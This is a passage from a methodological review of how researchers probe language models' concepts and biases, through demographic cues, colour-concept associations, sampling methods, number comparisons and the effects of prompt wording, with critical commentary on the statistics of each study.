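The kind of cue made more difference than the group. Shifts for the same group correlated at only 0.66 across different kinds of cue, while shifts for Black and White users correlated at 0.98 within one kind. Stating the user's group separated Black from White users most, but their shifts still correlated at 0.89. Results for gender were similar.

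The high correlations are less informative than they look, because both shifts are measured from the same uncued answer. Each list has 100 names for Black users, so if names had no effect and answers varied only by chance, the average with a name would use 100 times as many answers as the average without one. Chance variation in the uncued answer would then dominate both shifts, and they would correlate at 100/101, or 0.99. Adding a note before the question could also change the answer, whatever name the note contained. These problems weaken the claim that models barely distinguish the groups, but they strengthen the case that cues differ, since a shared baseline should raise all the correlations.

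Comparing groups directly avoids most of this problem. Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users. The ratio was usually close to 1 when names or dialogue histories indicated the user's group, but often wasn't when the user wrote in a dialect or stated their group. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, results from some cues suggested that Black users got more positive answers, while results from other cues suggested the opposite on the same questions. A researcher who used only one cue could have reported a bias in either direction, depending on the cue.

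### Why the cues disagree

One reason is that the models may not connect a cue with the group. Tonneau and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to infer the user's race from each prompt. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, the model answered correctly 99.4% of the time. It was correct 14.8% of the time when the cue was dialect, 5% to 12% when it was a name, and under 2% when it was a dialogue history, because it nearly always answered "White". The researchers caution that such answers don't show what the model represents internally. Information about race might still be recoverable from the hidden states when the answer is wrong.

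Cues also change a prompt in ways unrelated to the group, such as how hard it is to read. The researchers measured reading difficulty as the US school grade a reader would need, estimated from word and sentence length. Questions without cues were at about grade 6. Dialogue histories raised the level by 4.5 to 5 grades, stated groups by 1.6 and names by just over 1, while dialect lowered it by 0.65.

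A regression on Llama's answers separated some of these influences by comparing versions of the same question. The next table gives the change associated with each factor when the others stay the same.

| Factor | Yes, seek care | Yes, it is illegal | Recommended salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| model infers Black, not White | +5.9 points | +5.9 points | +$609 |
| cue for Black, not White | +0.3 points | −1.7 points | +$167 |
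| one grade harder to read | −1.3 points | −1.7 points | +$126 |

A dialogue history that raises the prompt's reading level by five grades would be associated with a drop of about 6.5 percentage points in advice to seek care, around 20 times the effect of the racial cue. Reading difficulty may partly stand in for other features of long conversations, such as their topics. Even so, a researcher who compared dialogue histories with names might easily mistake this difference for an effect of demographic information. Together, all the factors explain less than 5% of the variation in answers within each question.

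Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues instead of one, choosing cues that people from the group actually produce when they use a model, and controlling for whatever else each cue conveys. They acknowledge that their study covers only one country and two attributes, and that yes-or-no answers can't show differences in tone or explanation. They also suggest that the concept itself may be flawed, since a model may not respond to a user's race in a single way that every cue could reveal.

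### Naming a concept and pointing to one

The two uses of short descriptions differ in how directly the stimulus identifies what is being studied. "Afraid" names the concept under study, and the human ratings are of that same word. "Tyrone" only makes it more likely that the user is Black and male. The name may also suggest an age, a region or a social class. The rest of the prompt doesn't fix any of these, so any of them could be responsible if the answer changes.

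A stated group is closer to an emotion word, since it names the category. But it is unusual in a request for advice, so the model may treat it as a hint that race matters to the question. Dialect changes the wording of the question itself, so the template is no longer fixed, and a change in grammar can't be separated from a change in the apparent speaker. A dialogue history isn't a minimal prompt, because it adds several turns of text.

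Emotion words also carry extra information. "Tense" is a grammatical term as well, and "satisfied" often describes customers. The template makes the intended meaning likely but adds its own associations, so Tonneau and colleagues' test would be useful for emotions too. One could present "afraid", "scared" and "frightened" in several templates and check whether they stay closer to each other than to "angry", which also describes an unpleasant, agitated state. If changing the template moved "afraid" further than replacing it with "angry" did, the map would mainly reflect the wording of the prompt.

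## Asking for an answer instead of reading hidden states

Most of the evidence so far comes from the hidden states of open-weight models. With closed models, a researcher has to ask for an answer and gets back only text and sometimes the probabilities of a few likely tokens. The prompt also has to be longer, because it must specify the kind of answer and its format, and these instructions can affect the result.

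Researchers have asked models for ratings, colour codes, choices between two colours, and single words whose probabilities they could record. Many of the results below date from 2023 and 2024 and concern GPT-4 or models with about seven billion parameters. They are out of date as evidence of what current models can do, but researchers still use the methods, which have the same weaknesses.

### Ratings of pairs

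The similarity ratings that Marjieh and colleagues collected from GPT models reproduced the colour wheel and a spiral of tones. The human results may have been in the models' training text, since four of the six human datasets were classics. The researchers collected the other two, on pitch and consonants, themselves, so those could not have been. Yet the models matched people far better on pitch than on taste, one of the classics, which is the opposite of the pattern memorisation would have produced.

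When a model rates two colour codes against each other, similar spelling can also raise the rating, as it does for ordinary numbers. Rating a code against a word avoids this, since "#9B081A" and "apple" have almost nothing in common as text. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color-Concept Associations* (Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss, 2024) had GPT-4 rate 71 colours against 70 concepts, ranging from "banana" to "justice".

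The researchers' prompt described the model as "an expert on color-concept associations". It said that a hex code and a concept word would follow, and instructed the model to "Rate on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, using 3 decimal places". The next three lines gave the concept, the colour code and a request to answer with only the number. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero, so that the model always produced its most probable next token. They therefore collected one rating per colour-concept pair, 4,970 in all. The human ratings came from 720 people, who saw patches of colour and moved a slider.

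For each concept, the researchers correlated GPT-4's ratings with the average human ratings across the 71 colours. The mean correlation was 0.67, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human participants. Correlations for individual concepts ranged from 0.08 to 0.93, and 59 were significant. GPT-4 did better on concepts that people associate with a few specific colours. Concreteness also seemed to help, but it made no significant difference once the researchers took this specificity into account.

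People had first looked at all 71 colours and chosen the best and worst match for each concept. Adding this step to GPT-4's prompt left the mean correlation almost unchanged, at 0.66. Averaging ten ratings at temperature 1 raised it to 0.69, with little gain after the first three.

GPT-4 also matched people about as well as methods that estimate colour associations from photographs. For 14 fruits and vegetables, the mean correlation was 0.80 for GPT-4 and 0.71 for a neural network that colours black-and-white images. (A second image-based method has exactly the same printed scores as that network for all five fruits they share, so one set may be a copying error.)

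A hex code only represents the patch that people saw, but multimodal models accept images, so a researcher can give them the same stimuli. Dickson, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing perceptual judgments in large multimodal models and humans*, examine whether such models could replace the participants who normally provide perceptual judgements.

### Sampling colours through repeated choices

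In a rating study, the researcher has to choose the colours in advance. One could instead ask the model directly for the colour of a strawberry, but a strawberry can be many shades of red. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, tried to recover the whole range from GPT-4. They wanted the distribution $p(x \mid c)$, which gives the strength of association between each colour $x$ and an object $c$. They wrote colours as hue, saturation and lightness (HSL) and compared four methods:

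- In direct prompting, they asked "What color matches the following object: strawberry" and required three HSL numbers.
- In direct sampling, they drew a random colour and asked, for example, "Does the color [300, 97, 48] match the following object: strawberry?" They kept the colours that received a yes.
- In Gibbs sampling, they supplied two of the three HSL numbers and asked for the missing one, taking each number in turn.
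- In Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), they repeatedly offered two colours and carried the chosen one forward.

The MCMC procedure has four steps:

1. Start with any colour $x$.
2. Propose another colour $x'$. In 90% of rounds it lies near $x$, with each HSL number typically changing by about five. In the other 10% it comes from anywhere in the colour space, so the chain can't get stuck in one region.
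3. Ask "Which color better matches the following object", name the object, and give the two colours as options A and B in random order.
4. Record the chosen colour, use it as the new $x$, and go back to step 2.

One strawberry prompt offered a very dark red and a violet. Neither is a good match, but the model only has to say which is better, and over many rounds the chain should move towards better ones. It samples from $p(x \mid c)$ if the model accepts the new colour with probability

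$$A(x' \mid x, c) = \frac{p(x' \mid c)}{p(x' \mid c) + p(x \mid c)}.$$

Multiplying this by $p(x \mid c)$ gives the rate of moves from $x$ to $x'$. The rate is the same if we swap $x$ and $x'$, so moves in the two directions balance and the proportions of colours stay stable.

The condition is demanding. If GPT-4 associates strawberries three times as strongly with a certain red as with a certain pink, it has to choose the red 75% of the time. If it always chose the more strongly associated colour, the chain would move towards the strongest association, and the sample would understate the range of colours GPT-4 associates with strawberries. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect, because the odds of choosing one option over the other are raised to the power $1/T$ at temperature $T$. Halving the temperature from 1 would turn odds of three to one into nine to one. Zhu and colleagues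 used a temperature of 1. They acknowledge that the method depends on how well the model's choices fit the assumption.

They ran each sampling method four times for 500 rounds. Their human data came from an earlier study in which people adjusted one HSL number at a time with a slider, and the average of five people's settings became the starting point for the next group. To compare the two distributions, they divided the colour space into 1,800 boxes and calculated the Hellinger distance, defined by

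$$H^2 = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\text{boxes}} \left(\sqrt{p_{\text{human}}} - \sqrt{p_{\text{model}}}\right)^2.$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

| Object | Direct prompting | Direct sampling | MCMC | Gibbs sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chocolate | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| lemon | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| strawberry | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
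| grass | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| eggshell | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| lavender | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

MCMC's colour distributions were the closest to people's for four of the six objects. Its advantage was modest, with an average distance of 0.91 compared with 0.95 or 0.96 for the other methods, and all four methods' distributions hardly overlapped with the human ones. MCMC also located people's most typical colour best for four objects, but it was the worst of the four methods for eggshell and lavender.

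Sparse data probably explain part of the large distances. Two independent sets of 500 answers drawn from the same uniform distribution over 500 boxes would still have an $H^2$ of about 0.4. Averaging five people's answers at each step also makes the human distribution narrower than the distribution of individual answers. The table is therefore better for ranking the methods than for judging how closely GPT-4's colour associations matched people's.

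### A map from one-word answers

When the answer is a single word, a researcher may not need to sample at all, because some companies report the probabilities of likely tokens. An informal experiment published online in 2025 used these probabilities to draw maps of the world. The prompt gave a latitude and longitude and told the model to say "Land" or "Water" and nothing else. Each point on the map then showed

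$$\frac{P(\text{Land})}{P(\text{Land}) + P(\text{Water})}.$$

A full map with points two degrees apart takes about 16,000 prompts. The smallest model, with 500 million parameters, labelled every point as land. Maps from somewhat larger models showed smooth blobs of land roughly where the continents are, and maps from some of the largest showed recognisable coastlines. The blobs are evidence that the models were not relying only on memorised city coordinates, which would produce scattered spots of land around the cities.

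A good map is stronger evidence that a model knows geography than a bad map is that it doesn't. Many people could sketch Africa from memory but couldn't say whether 15° south, 5° east is in the sea. A model might likewise know the shapes of continents but be unable to connect them with coordinates.

The formula also leaves out answers other than the two words. If a model gives "Land" a probability of 2% and "Water" 1%, the map shows 67% land, although the model would almost always say something else. For models without published token probabilities, the experiment repeated each question, usually four times. Four answers can give only five different values for the share of "Land". If the true share is one half, the typical error is 25 percentage points.

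The same technique would suit colour. One could ask the model whether each hex code in a grid is red and plot the probability of "yes". The plot would show where the model's category of red ends and how gradual the boundary is, which a map of 14 colours cannot show.

### What one answer hides

Suppose a model asked for the colour of optimism gives yellow a probability of 40%, green 35% and blue 25%. At temperature zero it answers yellow every time, as would a model that gives yellow 100%. Averaging repeated answers doesn't recover these probabilities either, because the average of a red and a green is a brownish colour that the model may never have given.

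At temperature zero, a model may not answer with its most probable hex code. For example, a model that writes codes one digit at a time might give a 3% probability to each of 20 codes that start with F, and 40% to a single code that starts with 0. F is then the more probable first digit, at 60%, so the model starts with F and ends up with a 3% code instead of the 40% one.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, studied this hidden variety in models with seven billion parameters. They asked "What is the HEX code of the color you most associate with the word", followed by one of 199 words. The prompt required the model to guess even if it was unsure. For each word, they simulated 150 people and collected two answers from each. They varied the simulated people by raising the temperature or by adding text before the question, such as a description of a person's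 age, home town and job.

People had done the same task by clicking on one of 88 colours, twice per word. For each participant $s$, Murthy and colleagues compared the distance between the participant's own two choices with the average distance between different people's choices. Distances are in CIELAB, and $S$ is the number of participants:

$$d_w = \frac{1}{S}\sum_s \frac{\left|\Delta E_{\text{internal}}(s) - \Delta E_{\text{population}}(s)\right|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

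No model reached the human average of 15.82 across words. The researchers also compared models before and after alignment, by which they mean extra training on human or AI preferences. Aligned models mostly scored the same or lower, except for a Gemma pair when the researchers varied the temperature. Some models often failed to give a valid code, leaving only three complete pairs for colour.

The researchers take a high score as a sign that individuals hold different concepts, but the score can also be high when everyone holds the same one. Suppose everyone associates a word equally with red and green, two colours 100 units apart, and picks at random. Each person's two answers are either 0 or 100 apart, the population average is 50, and the score is 35, even though everyone has the same concept. The evidence that models gave less varied answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that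 they simulated fewer points of view.

The examples support the weaker conclusion. For abstract words such as "optimism", people chose colours from across the range, while the models' answers fell into a few groups. The groups were usually easy to explain, such as green for "jealousy" and gold for "fame".

In a second test, people and language models chose which of two things was more similar to a third, for example whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. A statistical model used people's answers to estimate the probability that a word stands for more than one concept in the population, which was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. For most language models, the estimate was lower than for people and did not rise for politicians.

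### Colour associations as a board game

The board game Hues and Cues is a contest based on the same kind of association. According to *Hues and Cues* (2025), one player gives a one-word clue for a colour, and the others guess the colour by placing markers on a board of colours. In a second round, the clue may have two words. Players score by how close their markers are to the target.

*Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026) used the board's 480 colours to compare 162 models with 316 people on 100 words. The models were CLIP-type models, which learn to match pictures with captions. The researchers fed in each word and an image of each colour, and took the colour whose representation was most similar to the word's as the model's choice. The models don't write answers, so the study is closer to reading hidden states than to asking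 a question.

A choice failed if it lay outside the region where 95% of human choices should fall. By this standard, people failed on 11% of food words and 20% of words from popular culture. Some models failed less often than people on concrete things. The SigLIP family, for example, failed on 3% of plant words, compared with 13% for people. But a lower failure rate doesn't mean that a model has more human-like associations. People inevitably fail sometimes because they differ from one another, while a model that always chose the average human colour would never fail.

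When the researchers looked at each model's five best colours instead of one, the failure rate often rose to between 40% and 70%. They conclude that the models miss people's secondary associations. Their test can't show this, because it compares the average position of the five colours with the average human position and doesn't look for secondary groups. The five colours are also likely to be neighbours on the board, and a tighter cluster makes a small difference more likely to be statistically significant.

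The individual errors are easier to interpret. Models did well on "banana", "pumpkin" and "blood", but for "apple", "toad" and "rage" they most often chose the same cell in the blue region. They also favoured that cell for many meaningless inputs, so it seems to be a default rather than a colour they associate with apples.

A text-only language model could play the game by naming a board position or a hex code. Giving it each clue several times would show whether its choices vary as people's do or keep returning to the same default.

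### Numbers that models represent but misstate

Models' answers about numbers can also be worse than their hidden states would allow. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Mixing notations caused the difficulty, since the models had no trouble when both numbers used the same one. Comparing "#9B081A" with "maroon" might be difficult for the same reason.

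The researchers first trained a linear map to predict a number's size from the hidden state at its last token. For Mistral-7B, the typical error was about 2.3% on the artificial questions and 19% on numbers in scientific papers. However, a map trained on ordinary decimals explained only 56% of the variation for numbers in scientific notation, and a map trained on scientific notation explained only 34% for ordinary decimals. The model seems to represent size somewhat differently in the two notations.

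The researchers then trained classifiers to tell from the prompt's final hidden state which number was larger. The classifiers were right 93.5% to 98.9% of the time. When the researchers asked the same models for an answer, with one worked example in the prompt, the models were right 50% to 70% of the time; guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1, a larger closed model, scored 94%.

The classifiers had learned from 8,000 problems, while the models had seen one example. A fairer comparison is between the classifiers and the models' answers after fine-tuning (further training) on the same 8,000 problems.

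| Model | Answer with one example | Trained classifier | Answer after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% |
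| Average | 57.3% | 96.4% | 91.6% |

Fine-tuning shrinks the average gap between classifier and answer from 39 percentage points to 5. Most of the original gap may therefore reflect what the models had learned about the task, though fine-tuning also changes the hidden states and may have taught the models to compare better.

The errors also suggest a problem with the task. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, which was the position of the correct answer in the worked example. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the numbers in the example, Llama-2-7B switched to the first number every time. Adding examples with the correct answer in varying positions improved every model's accuracy. But when the two numbers were within about 7% of each other, the small models still did no better than guessing, so they also had some difficulty with the comparison itself.

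### A model's choices compared with its own hidden states

Unlike questions about numbers, questions about how similar two words are have no right answer, so *From Associations to Activations* tests whether the pattern in a model's answers matches the pattern in its hidden states. It does this for its 5,000 nouns in eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

The researchers used two tasks. In the first, forced choice, they gave the model a noun with 16 candidates, and it had to pick the two most related to that noun. After 313 such trials, each of the other nouns had appeared once as a candidate. In the second, free association, the model wrote five words in response to the noun, and the researchers repeated this 126 times. In both tasks, two nouns counted as similar if the model responded to them with similar sets of words. The study took more than 17.5 million trials.

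The researchers correlated these similarities with the cosine similarities of the hidden states, after subtracting each layer's average state. They also tried several other sources of word similarity. They averaged the correlations over all models and layers and four ways of obtaining the hidden states.

| Source of the similarities | Correlation with a model's hidden states |
|---|---|
| hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 |
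| the model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText, an older set of word vectors | 0.20 |
| the model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

Answers and hidden states agree to some extent, but a correlation of 0.43 means they share less than a fifth of their variation. Other models' hidden states predict a model's hidden states much better than its own answers do. Most of what forced choice reveals also seems to be common to all the models. Predictions of similarities for new words from the other models, FastText and BERT, explained 57% of the variation on average, and adding both kinds of answers raised this to 59%.

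The disagreement doesn't show whether hidden states or answers are the better guide to a model's concepts. Hidden states also carry information about spelling, grammar and likely next words, which should not affect answers to a question about meaning. The answers are noisy because each candidate appears with a given noun only once and competes with 15 random others.

The large difference between the two tasks matters for anyone who has to work with closed models. Forced choice makes the model compare the same words repeatedly, while free association lets it say almost anything, so two related nouns may share few responses. The completions that Singh and Chopra print for their colours and tastes are also open-ended, so two descriptions with no words in common are poor evidence that the model represents the colours as unrelated. Ratings or choices over a fixed set of colours would be a better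 test. In an open-weight model, researchers could compare those answers with the hidden states for the same codes.

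## How much the wording changes the result

Comparing a model's answers with its hidden states means using two different prompts for the same stimuli. If the answers and hidden states disagree, the wording could be the reason. Similarly, any map made from a single template might have been different with another template.

### Three effects of a new template

A new template can move all the hidden states in the same way, move each one differently, or lead the model to do a different task. Suppose $h_i$ is the hidden state for stimulus $i$ under one template. Under another template it becomes

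$$h_i' = h_i + s + e_i$$

where $s$ is the average change over all stimuli and $e_i$ is the part specific to stimulus $i$. The difference between two stimuli is then

$$h_i' - h_j' = (h_i - h_j) + (e_i - e_j).$$

The shared shift $s$ cancels, so it can't affect ordinary straight-line distances or a map based on them. The specific parts remain and change the relations between stimuli. They can distort the map if they are large compared with the original differences.

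Cosine distance is more sensitive to a shift shared by all states, because it depends on angles measured from zero. For example, if states A, B and C are at (1, 0), (3, 0) and (1, 1), A and B point the same way, and A and C are 45° apart. Adding (0, 2) to all three puts A and B 30° apart but A and C only 8° apart, so A's nearest neighbour changes from B to C. Subtracting the average state first removes any shared shift. Singh and Chopra's formula omits this step, so even a shift that affects every colour equally could alter their maps.

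Different wording can prompt a model to do a different task, which can alter the relations between concepts for reasons that have little to do with the concepts themselves. Given #9B081A, a model might describe the colour under one template and write code for a web page under another. The dissimilarity matrix alone wouldn't show why the relations between colours had changed. The model's completions are more revealing, which is a good reason to print them, as Singh and Chopra do.

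Singh and Chopra print three forms of their colour template but do not report testing whether all three lead to the same map. Their bootstrap resamples the colours and keeps the template fixed, so its ranges do not include uncertainty due to wording. With 14 colours, running all three forms would take only 42 prompts per model.

### Wording and hidden states

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) did an early test of wording in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They fed Llama-2 models news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and artworks, then trained a linear map to predict each item's coordinates or date from the hidden state at its last token. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the map explained 91% of the variation in coordinates for places around the world and 75% of that in dates for headlines.

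They repeated the analysis with different prompts, starting from one that contained only the name.

| Change | Effect on the predictions |
|---|---|
| a question that asks for the location or date | little or none |
| a hint that the place is in the US or New York City | little or none |
| ten random tokens before the name | clearly worse |
| the name in capital letters | worse, but less so |
| reading the full stop after a headline | clearly better |

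Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that the representations are fairly robust to prompting. However, they apparently trained a new linear map for each prompt, which makes the test easier to pass. A new map can compensate for a shared shift, stretching or rotation of the hidden states, so the location could remain just as easy to recover even if the distances between those states had changed greatly.

The random tokens may have done so much damage because the researchers drew new ones for every name. Each hidden state then shifted differently, and no single map can undo all the shifts. Putting the same ten tokens before every name might have had a smaller effect.

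Robustness can also vary within one type of stimulus. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well linear classifiers could recover days, months and years from hidden states. Years usually formed the clearest ordered line, while the results for months and days depended more on the language and date format.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how far templates move the hidden states of individual words. They tested about 1,000 English words on 23 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their neutral template was "Thinking of the following concept: [word]." With five other templates, they asked for the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes or general knowledge about it. For each word, they subtracted the hidden state under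 the neutral template from the hidden state under each of the other five.

They conclude that context moves each concept in its own direction, but their numbers also imply a large shared shift. The displacements had a variance of 0.43 to 0.75 squared radians around their average direction, or a typical angle of 38° to 50°. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions would be about 90° from that average. Roughly 40% to 60% of a typical displacement's squared length therefore lies along the shared direction. Subtracting the average state would remove most of this shared part and leave the part specific to each word.

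The remainder depended partly on the kind of word. Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones; concreteness correlated with deviation from the average direction at −0.21 to −0.41. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less. These relationships are weak, but they suggest that checking the wording matters more for a map of emotion words than for a map of fruits.

The five templates cover different aspects of a concept, so some changes in the relations between concepts are desirable. For example, a lemon is close to a canary in colour and to a lime in category. The results therefore show that framing matters, but they don't measure how much a simple paraphrase would change the relations.

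Hu and colleagues also found that templates affect different models in similar ways. They used the similarities among displacements in Qwen2.5-7B to predict the displacements of new words in three models from other families, and did clearly better than chance. Singh and Chopra gave all four of their models the same templates, so if a template distorts the relations in a similar way in each model, agreement between the models can't show that the map is independent of the template.

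*Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026) reports a more reassuring result for models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. For each concept, the researchers learned a separate direction in the hidden states from each of several families of templates. Directions for the same concept from different templates were much more alike than directions for different concepts from the same template. But the researchers learned each direction from a whole set of texts, which may have averaged out the effects of individual wordings.

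### Fifty ways to ask for a preference

A model's answers allow a more direct test of paraphrases. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two items when neither choice was right or wrong. "Bouba" is a soft-sounding name and "kiki" a sharp-sounding one. A preference here means only that a model chooses items with some feature more or less often than chance.

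They used three sets of items:

- 200 random whole numbers from 0 to 999
- the 100 most common female and 100 most common male names in the 2020 US census
- 199 invented city names, which Gemini 2.5 Flash had generated

The first prompt was "Which of these two names do you prefer?" A language model paraphrased it in five rounds of ten, giving 50 wordings. For the other sets, the researchers replaced "names" with "numbers" or "cities". They paired each item with two others, which gave about 200 pairs per set, and presented every pair in both orders with all 50 wordings. This came to 20,000 comparisons per set for each model. The models included Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 35B.

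Several preferences appeared in all five models. The table gives the range of their win rates, averaged over the wordings.

| Item | How often it won |
|---|---|
| the larger number | 70–79% |
| a prime number against a non-prime | 60–73% |
| a name starting with a vowel against one that doesn't | 60–76% |
| the name more common among babies born in 2020 | 65–75% |
| the name more common among babies born in 1960 | 34–42% |

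Some preferences for types of city name were also stable. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, names from mythology and ancient history did well under nearly every wording, while names based on medieval trades or chess did badly.

A raw win rate doesn't show which feature caused the choice. Multiples of ten won only 37% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, which Blumer and colleagues describe as avoidance. But when they compared numbers that were otherwise as similar as possible, being a multiple of ten increased the win rate by 31% to 35%. Multiples of ten can't be prime and often have low digit sums, both of which were associated with losing, so these features may have hidden a preference for round numbers. The raw figure also comes from only about 44 pairs.

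To measure the effect of wording, the researchers calculated each feature's win rate separately for every prompt. Each rate came from about 400 comparisons, so it would vary somewhat by chance. The variation between prompts was significantly larger than chance would explain in 12 of 14 cases across models and sets. Both exceptions involved Gemini 3 Flash.

The clearest outlier was the wording "which one would you put first?", which Gemini 2.5 Flash apparently treated as a request to sort rather than a question about preference. It usually chose the name that came first in the alphabet. For numbers, it chose the smaller one, which would reverse its usual preference for larger numbers.

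Other effects are harder to explain. "Please identify your preferred option" was also an occasional outlier, although it seems to be a direct request for what the researchers wanted. Prompts phrased as commands tended to bias the results towards whichever item came first. Words such as "select" or "endorse" produced stronger preferences than words about appeal or feeling.

Blumer and colleagues also tested whether each wording produced a consistent ranking. In an earlier dataset that covered every possible pair, they estimated the smallest share of choices that would have to be reversed to make them all fit one ranking. For numbers, that share was 0.2% with "put first" and about a third with "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?" The most consistent prompt was one that had changed the task, so high consistency is poor evidence that a prompt measures what the researcher intended.

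Combining the wordings made the comparisons of names more consistent. When each prompt had one vote on every comparison, only 7% of the majority choices conflicted with a single ranking. For individual prompts the share was 10% to 28%, except for one prompt that put the names in almost perfect alphabetical order.

Wording accounted for 1% to 20% of the variation in win rates, and the particular pair of items for 3% to 43%. Most of the rest was noise. These shares can differ between sets of stimuli, even within one model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, wording explained 20% of the variation for numbers and the pair explained 10%, but for names wording explained 7% and the pair 42%. A test of paraphrases on one set of stimuli therefore can't show how much wording matters for another.

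### Wording compared with the choice of model

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, conclude that the choice of model matters more than the prompt. They gave nine open-weight models a description of a traveller, a departure airport and a list of 300 US airports, and asked for the probability that the traveller would choose each destination. They repeated each request up to 20 times and averaged the results. They ran similar tests with restaurants and household products.

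They compared two distributions $p$ and $q$ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JS}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y p_y\log\frac{p_y}{m_y} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_y q_y\log\frac{q_y}{m_y}, \qquad m_y = \frac{p_y+q_y}{2}$$

where $y$ runs over the destinations. It is zero when the distributions are identical and increases as they overlap less.

| Comparison for air travel | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Llama 8B and 405B | 0.50 |
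| Llama 8B and 70B | 0.47 |
| Llama 70B and 405B | 0.36 |
| travellers of different ages | 0.33 |
| regional airport and large hub | 0.31 |
| travellers with different education | 0.26 |
| with and without a description of the traveller | 0.13 |

The models differed on the most likely destinations as well as the rare ones. The two larger Llama models agreed on the most likely destination for only 30% of travellers, even though each model's top five became stable after a few repetitions.

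The advantage of model over prompt is less general than the conclusion suggests. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the 70B and 405B models can't be distinguished statistically from the largest prompt effects. Measured from a single airport, different sizes of Llama, Qwen and Mistral diverged by 0.14 to 0.33, almost the same range as the prompt changes in the table. (The prompt effects come from a different set of comparisons, so even this match is only approximate.)

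Most of these prompt changes also alter the information in the prompt, not just its wording. For example, an older traveller might reasonably prefer different destinations. Huang and colleagues tested only five paraphrases, and report that summary measures varied by about 10% on average across them. This figure isn't comparable with the divergences in the table, because summary measures can stay stable while the preferred destinations change.

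The two studies are therefore compatible, since wording can change a model's answers even if switching models changes them more. Blumer and colleagues show that paraphrases can strengthen, weaken or reverse a preference within one model. Huang and colleagues show that changing the description of the traveller can alter a model's answers less than switching to a model of a very different size. The studies give different impressions of how much models have in common, but they measure this at different levels of detail. Five models can all favour larger numbers on average and still disagree about many particular pairs.

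For a direct comparison, researchers would give several models the same pairs and paraphrases, then calculate how much of the variation comes from the model, the wording and the items. Blumer and colleagues used the same 50 wordings throughout, so their data could probably support this analysis. A concept map made with one model and one template can't show how much the result varies with the model or the wording.

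### What models supply when the prompt is nearly empty

The shorter a prompt is, the more its output depends on the model's own tendencies. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, studied these tendencies with 36 openings that name no topic, including "Actually," and "Let's break this down." as well as some that were only punctuation. They collected 256,000 continuations, 16,000 from each of 16 models with 3 to 671 billion parameters. A language model then labelled the topics.

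The model families produced different kinds of text. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, wrote about programming in 27.1% of its texts and mathematics in 24.6%. Llama's most common topic was literature, at 9.1%. DeepSeek wrote about religion in 4.6% of its texts, compared with under 0.05% for GPT-OSS, and Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions. The model that labelled the texts was itself a GPT-OSS model, but the main findings held with other labellers.

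How often a model writes about a subject is a poor guide to its ability in that subject. GPT-OSS wrote about law in under 0.2% of its texts, the lowest share of any family, but Kwon and Zou note that it doesn't necessarily do worse on legal tests. Likewise, a model that rarely mentions colour unprompted may still know a great deal about it.

In a colour study, the same template may lead different models to perform different tasks. A model with a strong tendency to write programs might treat a hex code as part of a web page, while another describes a shade of red. The words "description of the color" should reduce this difference, but nobody has measured by how much.

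Kwon and Zou also left out the chat template, the markers that normally separate a user's message from the model's reply. When they included it, models often responded to an opening with a short question about what the user wanted. Researchers who read hidden states should therefore report whether they used these markers, even if the visible words are the same.

### Nonsense stimuli as a control

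A model with a default answer can be right by accident. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues tested for this in their colour-board study by giving their 162 image-text models 16 inputs with no obvious colour: four numbers, four common function words such as "the", four invented words such as "Glimborp" and four random strings. A model with no default should choose varied colours.

Many models kept returning to a default colour. For 45 models (28%), this was usually the greyest cell on the board, which the board's colour regions place in blue, so the lean towards blue is partly a lean towards grey. Another 44 models (27%) favoured a stronger colour, which could be blue, yellow, green or pink, and 73 (45%) had no consistent default.

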